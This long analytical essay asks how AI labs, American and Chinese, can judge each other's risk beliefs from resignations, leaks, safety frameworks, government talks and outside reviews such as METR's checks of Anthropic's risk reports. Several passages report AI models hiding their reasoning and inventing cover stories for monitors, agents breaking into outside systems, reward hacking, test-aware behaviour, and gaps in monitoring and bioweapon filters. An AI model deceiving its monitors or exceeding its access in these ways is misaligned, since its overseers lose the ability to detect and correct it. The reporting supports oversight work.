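Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. At the time, OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Until then, a rival had no way to know whether an employee who left quietly was satisfied with the company or had signed the promise.

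That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, The Hill reported. They asked the companies to stop using such agreements and to protect critics from retaliation, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies*. Anthropic promises in its current policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but the promise does not mention confidentiality agreements. Whistleblower laws may also protect some employees, but those who speak out still risk their careers, their relationships with colleagues and often their shares.

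David Robinson's resignation may be more revealing than most, because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He was well placed to see any gap between what the staff believed and what the company published. Digital Market Reports reported in October 2026 that he had called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. But Robinson's complaint was about how the company worked, so a rival can't turn it into an estimate of the danger.

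Resignations also have a statistical problem similar to the unilateralist's curse. Any employee can resign publicly, so the most worried one is the most likely to. If worry among 5,000 employees is normally distributed, the most worried employee will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above average. Large labs will therefore have alarming resignations even if most staff are calm. Several departures from one small, well-informed team would be stronger evidence.

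The departures also change the makeup of the remaining staff. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are worried and half of them leave, the worried share falls from 30% to 18% without anyone changing their mind. A rival that surveyed the staff before and after might think the lab had found reassuring evidence.

### Those who stay and speak

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported Coxon in public and kept his job. He personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The company's August risk report covered models it already had, and Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*. His estimate and the report's may therefore not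 conflict, and a rival that averaged them would be combining estimates of different risks.

Anonymous employees have gone further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the sources, the most advanced models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or inventing cover stories for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

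Two dozen people are a tiny share of the roughly 16,000 Trask counted at the two companies. Some of the sources worked elsewhere, and all of them chose to talk to a journalist. But they described specific behaviour in models that rivals could not test, which makes their account more useful than another general warning. Their account also fits Amodei's announcement six days later that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

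Several employees also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, whereas Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks had called senior staff the most concerned. Both could be right if Marks was thinking of senior researchers, or if the two companies differ. Executives might also be very worried about superintelligence in general but underestimate the faults of the model they are about to ship. Rivals would need to know which explanation is right, since only the last would make a reckless launch more likely.

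### Which belief should a rival use?

To predict whether a lab will launch, a rival should try to learn what the decision-maker believes and how far colleagues could resist. That information can go out of date quickly. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training.

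A rival estimating the danger should give more weight to the people who know the evidence best, usually those who test and monitor the models. But worried people often choose this work, and the rival has to allow for that. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and the other lab's safety team objects to 95% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. An objection from the team should raise the rival's estimate only to 53%, but an approval should lower the estimate to 25%. For executives who approve nearly everything, a refusal is more informative than an approval.

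The range of opinion inside a lab also matters. If people who have read the same evidence put the risk anywhere from 1% to 30%, a rival that adopted the chief executive's 3% would be far too confident in that figure. Some of this disagreement may be about the company's future behaviour. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' actions can change the risk. An employee estimating the risk has to guess how the company will behave under pressure, while the chief executive may assume it will behave well.

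Anthropic could easily reveal this range. Under its policy, at least 200 employees receive the full risk report. It could poll them anonymously and publish the median and spread of their estimates. Employees who own shares might still skew their answers, and the company would choose who received the report. But a rival would at least have figures from people who had seen the evidence.

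## What can American and Chinese developers learn of each other's views?

An American lab can read its domestic rivals' risk reports, hire their former staff and follow their public resignations. It can do little of this with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), four of China's leading developers. Chinese labs can read a great deal about American labs' fears but have limited access to American models.

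| Evidence | American labs looking at China | Chinese labs looking at America |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Can download and test many of the best | Mostly closed, and several companies bar users in China |
| Risk assessments | Few from companies | Long system cards and risk reports |
| Rules for when to stop | One detailed framework, from a research institute | Danger thresholds in most large labs' policies |
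| Dissent among staff | Very little in public | Petitions, resignations and leaks |

### What Chinese developers have said

The heads of Chinese labs have talked far more about building advanced AI than about its dangers. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the American ban on advanced chips was his company's main problem. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AI would learn to improve itself and surpass humans, and he presented this as a goal. That November, Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, said he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, though he was talking mainly about jobs.

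Chinese AI companies have signed safety commitments that go further than their leaders' public statements. In May 2024 Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments on matters such as adversarial testing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes an analyst who saw "a surprising consensus" between these promises and American ones, but it warns that the Communist Party's goals for AI severely constrain what individual companies and scientists can do.

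The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green model routinely, must add safeguards to a yellow one, and should suspend development or deployment of a red one. The laboratory tested recent models and found none in the red zone. It placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and could not rule out yellow for help with biological and chemical weapons. A rival can learn more from the framework than from a founder's speech because the framework links test results to a decision to stop, though it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

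When the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in December 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had published no such framework. Neither had Moonshot, which the institute did not grade. These companies do publish some safety work. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an AI agent games its scoring system instead of doing the task. It also covered a new safety department at ByteDance and Zhipu's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages. Rivals can tell from this which problems the companies are working on, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

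The closest thing to a public Chinese risk judgment comes from outside the companies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. Official concern seems to have grown since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks.

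### Testing the model without knowing the maker

Chinese labs release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can measure what the models do. Government testers sometimes start before the weights are released, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in their joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The publication Lawfare summarised the result as showing that Kimi K3 was roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier.

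CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of comparable American models did. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

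These tests can't show what Zhipu believes. A company might release a model like this because it thinks the danger is small, because it wants customers, or because it expects defenders to gain more than attackers. The weights also don't record the argument that preceded the release, and outsiders can't test a model that the company keeps private.

Chinese developers can't easily do the same in return. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreigner's access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Some access evidently continues, since Lawfare reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale by training on their outputs. A lab that got access this way could hardly publish a safety evaluation based on it.

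### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

In October 2026, Moonshot gave its rivals better evidence of its views than a statement would have. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5%.

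The loss of 9.5 points is modest, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot said it had kept the model's general coding skills, which are what most customers pay for. It also claimed that the model rivals the top American ones at coding, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can test the released model, but to confirm the size of the loss they would also need the unfiltered version, and publishing that would release the hacking skills Moonshot says it removed.

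Moonshot could have had other reasons for the removal. A week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws. A week is too short to retrain a large model, but RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) shows that officials were already discussing such limits with AI companies by early July. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also said that summer that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table".

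Suppose a rival starts out 50% confident that Moonshot's leaders are seriously worried about AI-driven hacking. Suppose also that worried leaders would filter the data 80% of the time, and unworried leaders only 10% of the time. Seeing the filtering would then raise the rival's confidence to 89%. If pressure from two governments would lead unworried leaders to filter half the time, the rival's confidence would rise only to 62%. In either case, the rival learns something about the leaders' concern about hacking, but almost nothing about whether they fear losing control of their models.

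Moonshot explained that it aims not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit depends on what other developers' models can already do, so it will rise as American models improve. American labs' safety policies contain similar clauses about competitors, so a lab in either country can relax its standards without changing its mind about the danger.

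### Why silence means so little

A Chinese employee who thinks a model is dangerous has fewer ways to say so than Jacob Coxon had at Anthropic. The state censors public debate, and developers depend on its approval. According to RANE, officials discussed in July whether to make leaks of Chinese companies' AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Such a rule might make researchers hesitate to show an American colleague even a worrying test result. The lack of public alarm at Chinese labs is therefore weak evidence that their staff are not worried.

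Reassuring statements are hard to interpret too, because they may repeat official policy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for AI that was both open and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces this pairing to Xi's long-standing insistence on pursuing both development and security, and argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them for open models. A company that praises both openness and control is safe whichever way the policy goes, so its praise may not reflect its own view of the risks.

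Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and in regulation it also covers political content. China's 2024 security standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass a Chinese safety test mainly because it refuses to criticise the Party. Companies must file assessments with the internet regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public, so the state may know much more about their models than any competitor does.

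American export controls make a Chinese lab's conduct harder to interpret. Almost every AI researcher the Lawfare writers met in China complained of having too little computing power. If a Chinese developer trains a large model later than expected, a rival can't tell whether the developer was being careful or waiting for chips.

Few organisations could settle such questions for both sides. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies can also register for safety evaluations by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. But American labs have little reason to trust a state-affiliated examiner in Beijing, nor do Chinese labs have much reason to trust an office of the US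 Commerce Department, which restricts their access to chips. If labs shared tests instead of results, they would have less need for a common examiner.

### A warning from the other side

Chinese observers have their own reasons to distrust American warnings. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before the statement and released two powerful models five days after it. It also notes that Dario Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause.

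Much of this suspicion comes from the United States. The Fudan analysts cite the White House adviser David Sacks, American technology commentators and Sam Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing". A Chinese developer who doubts Anthropic can find most of the case against it among its American critics, and that case has the same weaknesses when made in China. One is that Amodei was discussing the danger long before he had any shares to sell.

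The argument from national security is more specific to foreign readers, and stronger. The Fudan analysis cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. It also argues that the company's two limits on military use, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect the American public. That seems an unfair description of the second limit, since foreigners are the most likely targets of such weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which the company said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Its refusal is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about those uses, but a Chinese lab would still have to ask what the American government would do with any time it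 gained from a pause.

In an interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Amodei argued that the United States should use chip controls to build a lead over China. He said that with a two-year lead, American labs could spend six months making their models safe. He was "relatively skeptical" about cooperation, partly because nobody yet had evidence of danger strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop. Fudan University noted that Anthropic published another case for chip controls in May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing.

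Amodei's position is consistent, because someone who fears both AI and the Chinese government could hold it. But it gives Chinese developers a reason to discount his warnings, since he cites the danger as a reason to limit their chips. A simultaneous pause would raise the same doubt, because a Chinese lab that was six months behind would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. An American lab could remove much of the suspicion by offering to stop several months before its Chinese rivals had to.

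Americans suspect a similar ploy. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that "Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and recommends pressure through export controls. At the main precedent, a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official says that China was unreceptive to the subject at first, then changed its approach partly because it saw little downside to talking. If so, China's willingness to talk is weak evidence of how worried it is.

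### "The Chinese won't pause"

In September 2026, Bessent rejected a pause, saying China wouldn't join one. He offered no evidence for this in the remarks that Axios reported. He also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

He is probably right that China would not stop alone. Its government treats AI as an engine of growth, and its labs are trying to catch up. The Fudan University analysts themselves write that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. But an American pause would more plausibly be part of an agreement, and there is much less evidence about whether China would accept one or keep to it. Washington has not proposed a joint pause, so China has not had to accept or refuse one. Xi's calls for human control suggest some interest, though he gave up nothing by making them.

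A Chinese official could make Bessent's argument with better evidence, because Trump said after the September summit that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). If each government cites the other's refusal as its reason to continue, their conduct shows only that neither will go first.

With a lead of about six months, American labs would have far less time to spare than in Amodei's two-year example, which supports Bessent's caution. But if Moonshot really depends on copying American models, an American pause would slow it down too. Bessent himself said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips.

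### The channels that opened in 2026

The American and Chinese governments had held no official AI dialogue for two years when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reported that they then agreed to start one. In September, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the American trade representative said the Washington summit produced "no specific new AI developments", and Mills says the two sides had agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other.

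Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump argued that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

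Both accounts therefore include human control, but Bessent's applies it to military action, while Xi's public remarks were about AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. The two sides' accounts also differed a year earlier, when Xi spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI but the American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

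A lab can learn little about its foreign rivals from such government statements. A promise to keep humans in military decisions doesn't limit what anyone trains, and a government can make that promise whether or not it takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. The incident channel could be more useful, because others can investigate a report that a particular model escaped its test environment. But governments will run the channel, and they have not said whether developers would receive the reports.

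### Why benign intent is hard to prove

Distrust between the two governments affects how each side views the other's labs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. The paper examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it can't, they may consider a preventive attack or develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

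The paper identifies two difficulties. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that a country's conduct today is weak evidence of how it would behave once AI had freed it from most outside constraints. The second, the "type shift" problem, is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may grow more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

Spending money to show goodwill also fails because an aggressive country can match any payment that a restrained one is willing to make. Suppose, to use invented figures, that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 30 to either country, and that the aggressive one would gain another 100 from dominating its rivals later. The restrained country would then pay up to 30 to reassure its rivals, and the aggressive one up to 130.

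A deposit works better if the country loses it only by attacking. In the example, a deposit of 120 would deter even the aggressive country. But if AI made that country so rich that it valued money only a tenth as much, the deposit would be worth just 12 to it and would not stop it from attacking. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing things that AI would not make plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also suggest housing AI chips in another jurisdiction, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after an attack.

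More conventional measures include regular diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force and secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be too weak alone, but several together might be enough. Some could also backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might lead people to think such weapons were close.

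The task gets easier if the adversary doubts that the threat is real. Suppose it would attack only if it put the chance of its own destruction above 20%. If it were certain that America would gain overwhelming power, and thought there was a 40% chance that America would use that power to destroy it, it would attack. If it instead thought there was only a 50% chance that such power was possible, and a 60% chance that America would get it if so, the same 40% estimate would give an overall risk of 12%, and modest reassurance could keep it there.

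## Can outsiders check a lab's safety conclusions against its evidence?

A lab that won't show its evidence to a competitor may still show it to an outside reviewer. The reviewer can read the test results, question the staff and tell everyone else whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion, without revealing details that would help a rival catch up. Most of these reviews have covered risk reports, in which a lab states how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has since reviewed several of the company's reports.

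A rival still has to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer usually has less reason than the lab to slant the answer, so its conclusions can be better evidence for the rival than the lab's own.

### Four faults and the access needed to find them

A published conclusion such as "the risk is low" can mislead in four ways, and each takes different access to detect.

| Fault | What a reviewer needs to find it |
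|---|---|
| The evidence does not support the conclusion | The full report, and enough expertise to follow it |
| The lab left out contrary evidence | Original records that the reviewer chooses, and staff who can speak freely |
| Nobody ran the decisive test | A complete list of the tests, and the model itself |
| The lab moved the standard for "safe" | Dated copies of its policy and of the definitions behind each threshold |

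Suppose that one in five of a lab's conclusions is wrong, and that unsupported conclusions, moved standards, omissions and missing tests each cause a quarter of the errors. A reviewer who reads only the report might catch 80% of the unsupported conclusions and moved standards, but none of the omissions or missing tests. If this reviewer finds no fault, the chance that the conclusion is wrong falls from 20% to 13%. If a reviewer who has the records and the model, and so also catches 60% of the omissions and missing tests, finds no fault, the chance falls to 7%.

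Outsiders can most easily find conclusions that lack support, and METR found one in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

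METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question. So a lab's poor argument doesn't show that the lab is wrong about the danger, but it is a reason to trust the lab's next argument less.

### From "low" to a blacked-out page

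Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July. It concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low. The worry is that AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can test or control them.

Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been in February. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Much of the remaining public evidence was about Anthropic's own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made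 its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase plausibly comes from AI, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

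METR read the private version of the report, where the sentence about speed was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public wording was "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

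The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's central estimate. But a rival could have read it as 1.3 and concluded that Anthropic was well short of a threshold it had almost reached. Karnofsky's worry about pressure to find that a threshold has not been reached applies most strongly when the estimate is this close to the threshold.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But the two differed on the early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed by then.

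### Twice as fast, compared with what?

On the same day, METR published a second, larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR's reviewers test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

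The evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. In the main analysis, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, this result implies a 40% to 50% chance that the pace had more than doubled. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

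The answer also depends on the baseline. If a lab's scores used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its best sustained period, a present rate of 20 is twice the average but only 1.7 times the best. METR compared Anthropic's pace with an earlier average, while the company's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger. A lab that wanted to avoid crossing its threshold could choose a faster baseline period without changing any data, so a reviewer has to check the baseline's definition as carefully as the measurement.

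METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it was trying to keep the evidence from rivals in particular. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which tells readers roughly what is missing. METR also said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

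Outsiders can sometimes test a conclusion whose evidence is redacted by checking whether the public figures are consistent. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She reasons that progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling progress through methods alone requires finding them two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times as much because new ideas also get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

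The match is encouraging but not strong evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose because staff voted with emoji on an internal chat system, and Cotra describes her own figure as very uncertain. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and by 10 November the company had decided that it had done so.

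METR's verdict on the July models came 113 days after the cut-off date. If the pace of progress really had doubled, Anthropic advanced about as far in that time as it once did in more than seven months. A rival deciding whether to launch in November would have learned only that the other lab's summer models were fairly safe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised by METR's findings than many readers were, noting that people with inside information had been saying publicly for months that AI was speeding up research. They could have said this whether or not it was true, and many outsiders discounted it. METR's study added a figure with a range, from people who had seen the data and did not work for the lab.

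### Records that nobody had read

Omissions are harder to find, because a lab can leave out evidence without knowing it exists. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts. Representative Greg Casar asked for more detail, and a follow-up letter from his office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

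Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. METR's request for records led Anthropic to the fourth incident before METR had read anything, probably because somebody at Anthropic had to work out which records existed.

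A second case concerned a safeguard that everyone assumed was working. Anthropic uses filters, called blocking classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted the company's disclosure in its August report that the filters had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic did not know this when it rated the risk in its February report, published during those eleven months. An expert could have read the February report line by line without finding the gap, because only the system's logs would have shown it.

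Anthropic volunteered both facts, which makes it a little more likely that it discloses what it finds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the August report as a moderately good sign for this reason, provided the company was not omitting the worst without saying so, but readers of the report can't check whether it was.

Some reviewers can't check a lab's conclusions against its evidence either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR using only the internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't tell whether a log is missing. Anthropic also included an assessment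 by Claude, but this is hardly an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

METR has tried to find faulty safeguards directly. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new ones. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring one important stage of training. OpenAI had not known about this gap, so a risk report could not have disclosed it to outsiders. OpenAI now monitors that stage for its most capable models.

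### Evaluators with a desk inside the lab

Until recently, most outside testing came late in a model's development. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI let some outside organisations run their own tests on early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing often covered only the final version, shortly before launch, and so missed much of the danger. A model may do harm inside the company long before customers see it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the missing filters and transcripts at Anthropic support it.

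An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with continuing access close to that of an employee. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started on these terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

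OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

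The scope of an outside assessment may matter more than the redactions. An assessor who agrees to study one kind of risk has no reason to open the files on another, so a report that doesn't mention the second risk gives no reassurance about it. A delayed finding can also be useless to a rival lab, which may have to decide about its own launch within weeks.

Someone also needs to check the redactions. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic let METR and an internal team read all the redacted text and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also read the unredacted version of a 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). Under the terms of the November assessment, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing text. A lab could still redact an alarming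 result under these terms, but it could not hide that it had redacted something.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, citing a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Like those supervisors, the evaluators would have inside access, but they would not have the same power.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | American bank examiners |
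|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Anthropic's consent | OpenAI's consent, within an agreed scope | Law |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Their agency can order changes and impose fines |
| Publication | METR publishes, with narrow redactions | They publish, with redactions and possible delays | Most findings stay secret |

METR's one advantage over bank examiners is that it publishes its conclusions, so rival labs can read them. A bank's competitors normally never learn what its examiners thought.

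Bank examiners have failed even with legal authority. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that collapsed in 2008, supplied more than a tenth of its supervising agency's revenue. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that the agency's examiners had identified over 500 serious deficiencies in five years, but that the agency had not forced the bank to correct them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and had not acted firmly enough on the problems they found.

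Overseers who are familiar with a firm can also soften a finding before anyone else sees it. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, said that her superiors pressed her to change a critical finding about the firm's conflict-of-interest policy and dismissed her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her for that reason.

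In most of these cases the examiners had seen the problem but nobody decided to act on it, so better access would not have helped. An embedded evaluator who cannot order the lab to do anything depends on someone else to act on the report, such as the lab's board, a customer, a government or a rival. This weakness matters less to a rival that only wants to know the truth, because it only needs the evaluator to be right and candid.

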